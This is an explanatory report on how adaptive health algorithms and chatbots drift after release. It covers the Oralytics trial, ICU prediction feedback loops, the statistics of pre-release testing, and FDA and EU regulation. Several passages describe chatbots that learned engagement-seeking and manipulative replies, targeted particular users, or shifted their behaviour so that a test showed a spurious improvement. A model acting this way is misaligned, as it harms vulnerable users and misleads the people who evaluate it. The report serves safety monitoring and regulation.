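The brushing score is the number of seconds spent brushing, minus the seconds spent pressing too hard. The researchers capped the score at 180 so that the algorithm would not encourage people to brush for too long. The penalty depends on the user's average score over the past week and on the share of decision points at which the app sent a prompt. Both figures give more weight to recent days. The table shows the penalties planned in 2022.

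| Share of recent decision points with a prompt | Average score of 111 or less | Average score above 111 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Above 50%, up to 80% | 0 | 100 |
| Above 80% | 100 | 200 |

Suppose someone who brushes well has received prompts at 60% of recent decision points. Another prompt would raise her next score from 110 to 120, but the penalty for sending it would reduce the reward to 20. Without the prompt, the reward would be 110, so the algorithm would learn to stop prompting her for a while.

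To write this formula, the researchers had to assume in advance that too many prompts were the main delayed harm and that good brushers would lose patience sooner. They also had to decide how many prompts were too many, and they used experts' judgement to set the thresholds. They could not learn any of this from their two earlier sets of brushing data, because nobody in those studies had received prompts.

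Trella and colleagues chose the size of the penalty for prompting by simulating users based on 13 people from one of the earlier studies. Algorithms without the penalty did worst in every version of the simulation. But the simulated users became less responsive under the same conditions that triggered the penalty. The simulation therefore showed that the penalty would help if the researchers' assumptions were right, but it could not test those assumptions.

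### What happened in the Oralytics trial

*A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports on 79 people from dental clinics in Los Angeles who each used Oralytics for 70 days between September 2023 and July 2024. Twice a day, before each person's usual brushing times, the algorithm decided whether to send a prompt. It kept the probability of a prompt between 20% and 80%, according to *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (2024). Participants had reported their usual brushing times before the trial. Because the app never updated those times, as *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (2026) notes, the algorithm could learn whether to send a prompt but not when to send it.

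Every Sunday morning, the algorithm updated a single policy for everyone, using all the data collected so far. People joined gradually, so those who joined later started with a policy already trained on other people's data. In simulations based on the trial, this shared policy produced an average brushing score of 69.7 seconds, compared with 69.4 when each person had a separate policy. Trella and colleagues conclude that sharing was worthwhile, although the 0.3-second difference is too small to matter for dental health. The result suggests that personal policies would have offered little benefit over 70 days.

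The researchers had also prepared fallbacks for technical failures. Each morning the system drew up a schedule of prompts for up to 70 days, so the app could use an old schedule if a new one did not arrive. If the system could not build a schedule properly, it sent each prompt with a probability of 50%. It left faulty data out of its updates. The trial needed all three fallbacks. The learning service went down twice, for two days each time, affecting 23 people in November and 24 in January. Even so, an engineering fault made the data from seven participants unusable.

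Staff got automatic emails about faults and checked a dashboard every day. Early in the trial they noticed that very few people had prompts scheduled, and found that another part of the system had sent blank schedules. They also checked for unreasonable numbers of prompts and for probabilities outside the permitted range, but found neither. Trella and colleagues define failures of learning as technical faults, such as malformed data, and exclude causes such as a change in the population. Their alerts would therefore not detect an algorithm that worked as designed but optimized a poorly chosen reward.

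It was also hard to tell whether the algorithm had learned anything. Over successive updates, its estimate of a prompt's benefit rose for mornings when the person had been brushing poorly, had received prompts fairly often and had not opened the app the day before. The researchers then simulated the trial 500 times with prompts that had no effect in that situation. The simulated estimates followed a very similar path, so the rise was probably due to chance.

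Two other results passed the same test. The algorithm learned that evening prompts helped poor brushers who had received few prompts and had not opened the app the day before. It also learned that morning prompts did not help good brushers who had received more prompts and had opened the app. Anyone monitoring an adaptive system needs a comparison like this, because a policy can change steadily without learning anything real about its users.

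The paper leaves the main health results to a separate analysis, and every group in the trial had the app. Tundra Space's *Personalized Digital Behavior Change Interventions to Optimize Oral Hygiene Behaviors* lists a randomised trial of 230 participants, due to finish in September 2027.

### When a prediction changes the data

Oralytics recorded its own prompts, so it could estimate how they affected brushing. By contrast, models that predict which hospital patients will die or deteriorate usually attribute the outcome to the patient alone, even if doctors changed the treatment because of the prediction.

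*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) presents an early simulation of this problem, using records of about 31,000 intensive care stays. In the imagined scenario, a model wrongly predicts that a patient will die, the doctor believes it and gives only palliative care, and the patient dies. The next version of the model is then trained on this death as if the prediction had been correct. To simulate this, the researchers changed a patient's record from survival to death whenever the model wrongly predicted death and the doctor trusted it.

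About 10% of the patients had died. The researchers set the initial false positive rate, the share of survivors whom the model predicted would die, at 20%. Among 1,000 patients, 900 would survive, and the model would wrongly predict that 180 of them would die. If doctors always trusted it, the next set of training data would show 280 deaths instead of 100.

With full trust, the false positive rate kept rising as the researchers retrained the model. After each update, they reset its cut-off to restore a rate of 20% on the accumulated data, but those data now included the false deaths. They could measure the true rate only on separate records that the model had not affected, and a hospital using the model everywhere would have no such records. In one test, AUC, a common accuracy measure based on how well a model ranks patients by risk, also stayed stable while the model classified more and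 more survivors as likely to die.

Once the model affected the data, retraining only on the past year's records was one of the worst methods, although earlier research had recommended it for keeping up with changes in a hospital. Retraining on all the records slowed the rise in false positives. In another test, a model trained on the first two years of records and never updated ended up more accurate than one retrained on records the model had affected, but less accurate than one retrained on unaffected records.

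Adam and colleagues call this a worst-case analysis. Real patients don't all die because a model says they will, and a hospital would probably notice if its death rate nearly tripled, though a smaller effect could be harder to detect. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, give a hypothetical example involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A model predicts 9% survival for a group of transplant patients, and the hospital's rule denies ECMO to anyone below 10%. These patients die without it, and the retrained model predicts 0%. Even if the treatment improves, the hospital won't find out that it could now save similar patients.

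The opposite error occurs when a model helps doctors prevent what it predicted. If the model warns of septic shock and prompt treatment prevents the shock, the warning looks like a false alarm. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated a model whose true accuracy never changed. When its warnings led doctors to treat an additional 16% of patients, the share of its warnings that seemed correct was about 65% lower than the true figure. A hospital might then retrain or abandon a model that was saving lives.

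Ansari and colleagues can correct the figures, but only with a good estimate of how well the treatment works. Another solution is to withhold predictions for randomly chosen patients, but this becomes hard to justify once doctors rely on the predictions.

Retraining can still help when a prediction doesn't affect the outcome. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, from July 2026, compared a model trained on 2016 and 2017 data with versions retrained regularly from 2018 to 2023. The average AUC was 0.875 without retraining and 0.893 with retraining every six months. This was a simulation, so the predictions could not influence who was admitted.

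Expert labels also offer some protection. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* describes an imaging system that developers retrain on scans that radiologists have labelled and corrected. Later treatment can't change what a scan showed, but radiologists who see the model's answer first may be inclined to accept it.

The evidence for harmful retraining loops comes from simulations and hypothetical cases. None of these studies followed a hospital through repeated retraining to see whether patients came to harm, so they show that such loops are possible but not how common they are.

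### Change over time and differences between hospitals

Hatherley and Sparrow distinguish variation over time from variation between hospitals, and either can make an accuracy figure misleading. A figure that a patient hears in March may describe a version of the system that the hospital has replaced by June, and even in March it may be wrong for another hospital's copy.

This makes consent harder. People can consent to using a system that will change, as long as they know what may change and within what limits. In Oralytics, updates could affect only how often reminders arrived and in which situations. Consent means much less if an update could change who gets a scarce treatment and the staff can't explain how. Early patients also bear more of the risk, because the system makes mistakes with them that later patients may avoid.

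Changes to a tool also make it harder for doctors to learn when to trust it, because they learn this by seeing where it fails. Suppose a doctor gets five warnings a week from a tool that is unreliable for dialysis patients, who account for one warning in ten. She will see about 26 warnings for dialysis patients in a year, which may be enough to notice that they are unreliable. If the hospital updates the tool every month, she will see only about two from each version. If she moves to another hospital, what she has learned may not apply to the copy there.

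Adam and colleagues also simulated doctors who trusted the model less as its false positive rate rose. This slowed the damage for one type of model but not for another. For the second type, the rate was measured on the original training data, where it fell as the cut-off rose, so the doctors trusted the model more even as it got worse on new patients. Doctors can adjust their trust sensibly only if the figures they see were measured on the current version of the model and current patients.

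Giving every hospital the same model would prevent copies from diverging, but a bad update would reach all the hospitals at once and leave no unaffected hospital for comparison. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest trials that randomly assign whole hospitals or units to use a model or not. Such trials would measure the model's effect on patients directly, but they can take years, and the model may be out of date by the end.

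### What carries over to chatbots

Drift is much easier to observe in Oralytics than in a chatbot. The algorithm could take only two actions and used four facts about the user, so the researchers could choose 16 situations and plot its estimates for each after every update. A chatbot can give an almost unlimited number of replies, and the same reassurance can help one person and harm another. The toothbrush also measured brushing twice a day, but no sensor records whether a chatbot's user is gradually losing touch with friends.

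Developers could still apply a similar burden penalty to things they can count. For example, they could lower the reward for replies that prolong a session once a user has chatted for three hours that day. They would first need evidence that three hours is too long, and the right limit might differ for someone with no other support. Penalising excessive reassurance would be harder, because a program would have to recognise reassurance and judge when there was too much of it.

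Chatbot developers could also randomise small choices, such as whether to suggest a break, and ask users later how they slept. This would help them separate the effect of the suggestion from differences between users. Random variation is less acceptable when a wrong choice could do serious harm, as in replies to someone who is suicidal. Adam and colleagues argue that clinics would not accept random decisions, because two similar patients might get different predictions.

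Fixed limits and fallbacks are easier to apply to chatbots. A company can cap the number of notifications a chatbot sends, whatever its algorithm learns, and keep an earlier version ready in case an update goes wrong. But it can't put a simple cap on how much a chatbot agrees with people. Trella and colleagues expect language models to need new kinds of monitoring, partly because their output is less predictable.

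Health apps may face more of these difficulties as developers let them make more decisions. In the new Oralytics trial, the algorithm will adjust the timing, frequency and content of prompts, according to Veeva's *personalized digital coaching for oral hygiene adherence randomized controlled trial*. Staff will still be able to count prompts to see whether people get too many, but they will also have to check the content.

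## Risk assessment before release: what it can detect and what it misses

Before releasing a chatbot update to everyone, a company can test it on volunteers, simulated users or a small share of its customers. Such a test can miss a harm that is rare, slow to develop, or confined to one group of users. It can also miss a harm that depends on how the user and the chatbot react to each other, or one that arises only when the company changes the system again. The table shows which of these harms a larger or longer test would detect.

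| Why a test misses the harm | Would more users help? | Would more time help? |
|---|---|---|
| It is rare | Yes | A little, if each week brings a new chance of harm |
| It is delayed | No | Yes, if the test outlasts the delay |
| It affects one group | Yes, but testing that group directly works far better | No |
| It comes from interaction | Not if each test is a single question | Yes, if the conversations also get longer |
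| The system changes later | No | No |

### Rare, delayed and concentrated harms

If none of 300 test users is harmed, the true rate of harm could still be about 1%. At a rate of p, the chance that none of n users is harmed is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is roughly 3/n. Statisticians therefore use 3/n as a quick 95% upper bound on the rate. A harm that affects 1 user in 1,000 has only about a 26% chance of appearing among 300 users. The test would need about 3,000 users for a 95% chance of including at least one case.

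A single case rarely shows that a chatbot caused harm, because people also become suicidal or psychotic without using one. Testers usually have to compare how often this happens among users of the new and old versions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1.0% to 1.1%, using a two-sided test at the usual 5% threshold, they need about 163,000 users in each group. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% takes only about 2,300 per group.

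OpenAI had 500 million weekly users in April 2025 and could run the larger test on less than 0.1% of them. A start-up selling a therapy app may never have enough customers to run it. Even OpenAI would find the harm hard to measure, because chat logs don't reliably record who has stopped seeing friends or gone into hospital. A huge sample also doesn't help if the company measures the wrong thing, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

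A 14-day test cannot detect a harm that begins on day 60, no matter how severe the harm is or how many people take part. In a 60-day test, more than a third of participants would be gone by the end if 5% of those remaining left each week. A 60-day test of GPT-4o would also have finished shortly before the next version arrived, because OpenAI released major updates about every ten weeks. Testers could instead look for an early sign, such as a user asking for the same reassurance more and more often. But someone would first have to follow users for months to find out whether that sign predicts harm.

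Averages can hide a harm that affects only one group. Suppose an update raises the risk of a crisis from 1% to 6% for 2% of users and changes nothing for the rest. The overall rate rises from 1.0% to 1.1%, so a test of ordinary users would need about 163,000 people per group to detect the increase. If the company knew which users were vulnerable and tested only them, about 210 per group would be enough. If the update also lowered everyone else's risk from 1% to 0.9%, the overall rate would stay at 1.0%, and a test that measured only the average would miss the harm.

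Standard benchmarks missed the chatbots that targeted particular users in work by Williams and colleagues. Clinicians can suggest groups to test, such as people with OCD or mania, but they might not think of every group that matters. In one of the Williams experiments, the model learned to pick out users by their favourite colour.

### Interaction and later change

Asking a chatbot more single questions does not reveal how it behaves in a long conversation. If a user can react to each reply in five different ways, ten turns allow nearly 10 million different conversations, which is too many to test. Evaluators therefore use simulated users that search for weaknesses, as in SIM-VAIL. This method is good at finding failures, but it gives poor estimates of how often they happen, even with ten times as many simulations, because users instructed to draw out bad replies are not a sample of the public.

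Testing today's version also can't measure what a later version will do. Suppose a company makes ten updates, and each raises the rate of some harm by 0.1 percentage points, taking it from 1% to 2%. If the company compares each update only with the one before, it needs about 163,000 users per group to detect the first increase and about 300,000 to detect the last. To detect the total increase by comparing the tenth update with the original, it needs only about 2,300 per group. A slow trend is therefore much easier to detect if the company keeps the original version. It can run that version on test prompts and simulated users, so no real users have to stay on an outdated product.

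### How ISO 14971 gets from hazards to controls

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, requires the maker to identify hazards and estimate their risks, considering foreseeable misuse as well as the intended use. The maker compares each risk with limits it has already set. If a risk is too high, the maker first tries to remove it by changing the design, then adds a protection such as an alarm, and relies on warnings only if neither works. It checks that each measure works and creates no new hazard, weighs the remaining risk against the benefits, and keeps collecting information after release.

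Risk assessment before release works well for a program that suggests insulin doses from a patient's weight. If someone enters 150 pounds as 150 kilograms, the program may suggest more than twice the right dose. The maker can foresee that mistake, ask patients to confirm the unit, cap the dose, and test every plausible weight.

A therapy chatbot is harder to assess. Suppose a patient with OCD keeps asking the chatbot whether the door handle is clean and gets a true answer each time, but eventually can't leave home without asking. To estimate this risk, the maker needs to know what share of patients with OCD would fall into the habit and what share of those would get worse. If the figures were 10% and 25%, the chatbot would harm 2.5% of its patients with OCD, but neither figure has been measured well. Under the standard, a maker that can't estimate a probability should consider the possible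 consequences instead. That gives little guidance here, since almost any open-ended chatbot could in principle contribute to a death.

Frequent updates also make risk assessment before release harder. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that under the quality rules of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a design change triggers new checks after release. But a generative AI product may change continuously, or perform worse over time without any distinct change. Lenz adds that FDA has not discussed how makers should define the requirements such a product must meet to pass a test.

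### Engagement-seeking as a foreseeable hazard

Engagement-seeking is a foreseeable hazard. Theory and training experiments show that rewarding approval can make a model more agreeable, and De Freitas and colleagues have described the replies that companion apps use to keep people from leaving. A company that trains on thumbs-up ratings, or chooses between model versions by how often users return, has no good reason to leave this hazard out of its risk assessment. It knows enough to test for engagement-seeking, though it may not know what form the behaviour will take or how many people it will affect.

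Some of these tests are easy to run. The company can say goodbye to the old and new versions several hundred times and count the replies that try to hold the user back. It can also ask both versions for the same reassurance on ten simulated days. It should run each test with an empty memory and again with notes about a lonely or trusting user, because such notes made several models more agreeable in earlier experiments. Even a perfect score leaves some uncertainty. De Freitas and colleagues got no manipulative replies in 200 goodbyes to Flourish, but by the 3/n rule the true rate could still be 1.5%.

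Developers can also test the training process. Before collecting any real ratings, they can run several rounds of the planned training with simulated users, a few of whom reward the model for validating them, and see how it changes. This gives them some information about versions that don't exist yet. If the model becomes manipulative, they have a clear reason to change the process. They learn less if it doesn't, because real users may reward something the simulated ones didn't.

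A company that knows which way a system is likely to drift may still not recognise the behaviour. In the study by Williams and colleagues, the filtered booking chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead of making false claims, so a test that counted false claims would have shown an improvement. A company also has to decide how much agreement is too much, since an update that agrees more often may be correcting a version that argued needlessly.

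### Which chatbots count as medical devices

No regulator requires most chatbot makers to assess risk before release as they would for a medical device. In the US, the FDA regulates software as a device if it is intended to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease, so general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini fall outside device law when their makers offer them for general use, even if many people discuss their depression with them. Companion apps such as Replika also fall outside it, provided that their makers make no medical claims. European device law also depends on the purpose the maker intends.

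Wellness apps are close to the boundary with medical devices. At an FDA advisory meeting in November 2025, Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association described products that people use for mental health even though companies market them for another purpose. Diana Zuckerman, president of the research group NCHR, called the distinction between wellness tools and medical devices flawed, because a vulnerable user can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes a consumer app for stress and relationship problems, said that well-designed wellness products could stay low-risk under existing rules. His company would benefit from that approach, but strict rules could push people who can't get therapy towards general-purpose chatbots with fewer safeguards.

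FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) reports that the agency had authorised more than 1,200 AI devices, but none that used generative AI for mental health. The month after the meeting, FDA cleared UpDoc, which combines a conversational language model with a fixed protocol and works under a clinician's supervision. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) cites UpDoc as an example of a narrow language-model product that can pass FDA review. UpDoc is not a mental health treatment, and Innolitics mentions no generative mental health device authorised since the meeting.

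### What FDA's advisers asked for

The FDA asked its advisers to consider a hypothetical prescription chatbot for adults with major depression who were not in therapy. The patient in the example had refused therapy but was willing to try software at home. The committee thought such a product could give people earlier access to help, especially in rural areas. The committee's concerns included missed signs of self-harm, drift, commercial incentives and dependence.

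FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) reports that the committee wanted makers to study how engagement relates to adherence, symptoms and clinical outcomes, because these relationships may not be well understood. Bradley Karlin, who spoke about how insurers assess digital treatments, warned that generative tools could promote engagement without clinical value.

The advisers also wanted trials to exclude as few patients as possible, measure daily functioning as well as symptoms, and compare the chatbot with something better than a waiting list. They also wanted makers to watch for drift and overuse after release, follow trends over time, and warn about excessive use on labels. But a warning may do little for the patient in the FDA's example. Zuckerman doubted that people who avoid therapy would heed one.

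Members considered over-the-counter versions much riskier, especially if the chatbot also made the diagnosis. They were strongly uncomfortable with letting children and adolescents use such products without a clinician. For this discussion, FDA defined children and adolescents as anyone aged 21 or younger.

When FDA's Pamela Scott applied ISO 14971 to these products, her examples of hazards included missed crises, misread symptoms and inadequate therapeutic content. A tester could look for each of these in a single conversation. Overuse and dependence, which the committee raised later, develop over many conversations. A maker that tested only for Scott's examples could miss overuse and dependence even if its product passed every test.

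### Changes that FDA approves in advance

Makers of devices that change after release can ask FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan, which lets them make the listed changes without a new application. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that FDA accepted the first such plans as early as 2020, several years before Congress explicitly authorised them. Under FDA's guidance, the plan describes each change, explains how the maker will develop, test and introduce it, and assesses its benefits and risks. The changes must keep the device within its intended use.

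A plan for a therapy chatbot might allow the maker to retrain it every three months on conversations that clinicians have checked. The maker could promise to test each version on the same simulated patients and to withhold any version whose rate of agreeing with false beliefs exceeds the original's by more than two percentage points. If the plan instead compared each version only with its predecessor, ten updates that each added 1.5 points would all pass, even though together they would add 15.

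Such a plan would not suit a chatbot that trained freely on its users' approval, because the maker could not say in advance what the training would change. The plan can control how often the maker retrains, what data it uses and which tests a new version must pass, but it can't protect patients from a kind of harm that none of those tests measures.

Many health products also depend on a language model from another company, which may update it on its own schedule. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that FDA is asking how device makers should detect and evaluate such updates. Innolitics recommends that makers negotiate for a fixed version and advance notice of changes. FDA has also suggested that model developers could voluntarily give the agency confidential information, including commitments to notify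 makers of updates, but it recognises that developers have little incentive to do so.

### Less evidence before release, more monitoring after it

In August 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that invited comments until 19 October. The paper is not guidance and proposes no change in policy, and the FDA leaves open whether it would need new legal powers. Among other questions, the FDA asks whether to accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a product's benefits and risks in exchange for closer monitoring after release.

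FDA takes its approach partly from the way doctors qualify. Examiners don't test a doctor on every case that might come up, and nobody can test a chatbot on everything a patient might type. Makers would run benchmarks first and then confirm the results in a more realistic setting. Innolitics, quoting the paper, lists five ways to do this:

- running the product on past patients' data
- running it alongside real care with its answers hidden
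- having trained actors play patients
- asking clinicians to judge its performance on real cases
- following patients in a prospective study

FDA says it might not require a prospective study in every case.

These methods differ greatly in how well they detect engagement-seeking. When a product runs on past data or with its answers hidden, no patient reacts to its replies, so a harmful loop can't form. Actors react, but testing with them doesn't show whether a patient would stop seeing friends two months later. Only a prospective study lasting at least two months could detect such a harm before release.

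The benchmarks have a similar limitation. Innolitics' list of ten areas includes resistance to over-reassurance, performance in long conversations, and drift beyond the product's purpose, but has no separate area for dependence or overuse. The FDA would also rate a product's risk by how independently it acts and how serious the consequences of relying on an incorrect output would be. The second measure doesn't cover the harm to the patient with OCD, because that harm came from correct answers.

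Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices through FDA review, strongly supports accepting more uncertainty in exchange for monitoring. It argues that a pre-release study covers only one version and one test population, and can bankrupt a company before it has anything to sell. Monitoring continues after the product changes and can find failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics also sells this kind of work, but it is right that a pre-release study can't test versions that don't exist yet. In an earlier letter, the American Hospital Association (AHA) argued that coordinating post-release evaluation with FDA's existing reviews could help streamline clearance.

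The main objections to the idea came before the paper, at the November 2025 meeting. Michael Abrams of the advocacy group Public Citizen said makers should analyse drift before authorisation, because FDA too often approves products first and evaluates problems later. Zuckerman considered it nearly impossible to evaluate systems that change constantly, especially with FDA's limited resources. Nicholas Jacobson, whose team developed the therapy chatbot Therabot, proposed that developers test their products continuously while FDA audits how they do it. This would require fewer FDA staff, but the company with the most to lose from a bad result would run the tests.

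FDA may not accept data collected after release in place of some evidence from before release, even if it likes the idea. Lenz points out that older FDA guidance already allows such data to fill some gaps in the evidence for other devices, but says the agency has been reluctant to rely on the data in practice.

RAPS's *GenAI* reports that FDA received more than 500 comments on the paper, with widely varying advice. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) supported rating products by their independence and the consequences of error, but opposed treating a product as riskier simply because patients use it directly. It pointed out that a tool collecting information for a later appointment is much less dangerous than one telling a patient to change a dose now. The distinction is fair, but when patients use a therapy chatbot alone, no clinician is there to notice that it has started agreeing too readily.

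A chatbot's maker can reasonably accept uncertainty about how often a rare harm occurs, because no affordable trial can measure it. The maker has less excuse for not knowing whether the chatbot becomes more agreeable when a simulated patient presses it, or whether its training loop rewards dependence. Both can be tested before release without putting a patient at risk.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act addresses learning systems more directly, but its strictest rules apply only to high-risk systems. These include AI medical devices that need an independent conformity assessment under device law. Article 15 requires makers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's future inputs. The hospital models that retrain on deaths influenced by their own predictions have this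 kind of feedback loop.

The Act also has a counterpart to FDA's change control plans. Under Article 43, changes that a maker planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as a substantial modification, so they do not require a new assessment. Article 72 requires makers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, following a written plan. They must also report serious incidents to the authorities. These could include a death or a hospital admission, but probably not a patient's gradual loss of contact with friends.

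The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk systems and August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

General-purpose chatbots are not usually high-risk under the Act, so these rules on feedback loops and monitoring do not normally cover them. Since February 2025, however, the Act has banned some manipulative techniques that materially distort people's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. It has also banned exploiting vulnerabilities due to age or disability with similar effects. Both bans cover a system's effect as well as its objective, so they could matter if a chatbot learned to manipulate people without anyone intending it. But a regulator would have to link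 the chatbot to significant harm, and the clinical evidence shows how difficult that is when harm builds up over months.

### What monitoring would catch, and whom it would catch too late

FDA's paper suggests repeating the original benchmarks, having clinicians review samples of real use, and watching for declining performance. Repeated benchmarks are good at detecting changes in a model's weights. Innolitics suggested running them every night, partly to detect when a supplier changes its model without warning. But benchmarks can't show that patients have started to use the product differently, and they will miss the effects of stored memory if the test accounts have none.

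Clinicians who review real conversations might notice both, depending on what they sample. OpenAI estimated that 0.03% of ChatGPT messages, but 0.15% of weekly users, show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment. A random sample of 1,000 messages would have about a 26% chance of including one with such signs. Reading a week of messages from each of 1,000 random users would raise the chance of including an affected user to about 78%. Clinicians would also see whether someone kept returning to the same worry, though reading whole histories takes longer and intrudes more on privacy.

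Usage data are cheaper than surveys and cover every user, but they can't show whether a chatbot is keeping someone awake or helping someone who can't sleep anyway. Staggered updates combined with regular surveys are the most promising way to detect gradual harm, though they would still miss very rare harms unless many people took part.

Regulators often depend on patients and clinicians to report rare harms. If they report one case in twenty and the maker investigates after ten reports, about 200 people will have been harmed by then. Some of them may not know there is anything to report, especially if they still find the chatbot comforting.

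Outside testers could shorten the delay. At the November meeting, two speakers from MIT, Celi and Hilel, asked FDA to require interfaces through which independent researchers, clinicians and patients could test a product. Their method uses simulated users to look for unusual failures. Other speakers asked for a national registry of patients' long-term outcomes, which would be slower than simulated tests but could record what happens to real people after they stop using the product. Without outside checks, FDA may have to depend on the makers. Kayla Cristales, a lawyer who spoke to MedTech Dive, thinks the agency may end up relying heavily on them to provide updates.

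Releasing a product in stages limits how many people are exposed before anyone notices a problem. If a harm affects 1 user in 1,000 from day 60, a company that releases an update to a million people at once may harm about 1,000 of them. If it starts with 10,000 people and waits 90 days, it may harm about 10. This works if the harm is unusual enough to recognise, such as a delusion about the chatbot itself. If the harm looks like an ordinary relapse, which 100 of those 10,000 people would have had anyway, the company could easily mistake ten extra cases for chance variation and might then release the update to everyone.

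The people harmed before the problem is detected are likely to include those who use the chatbot most, some of whom have no other help. The advisory committee did not settle who should be responsible for them. Jacobson said that developers should bear most of the responsibility when their product directly causes harm. Abrams warned that once FDA has authorised an autonomous product, its maker may use the authorisation as a shield, making it harder for people harmed by the product to seek recourse. If FDA authorised products on less evidence, patients would take a larger risk, possibly with no easier way to get compensation.
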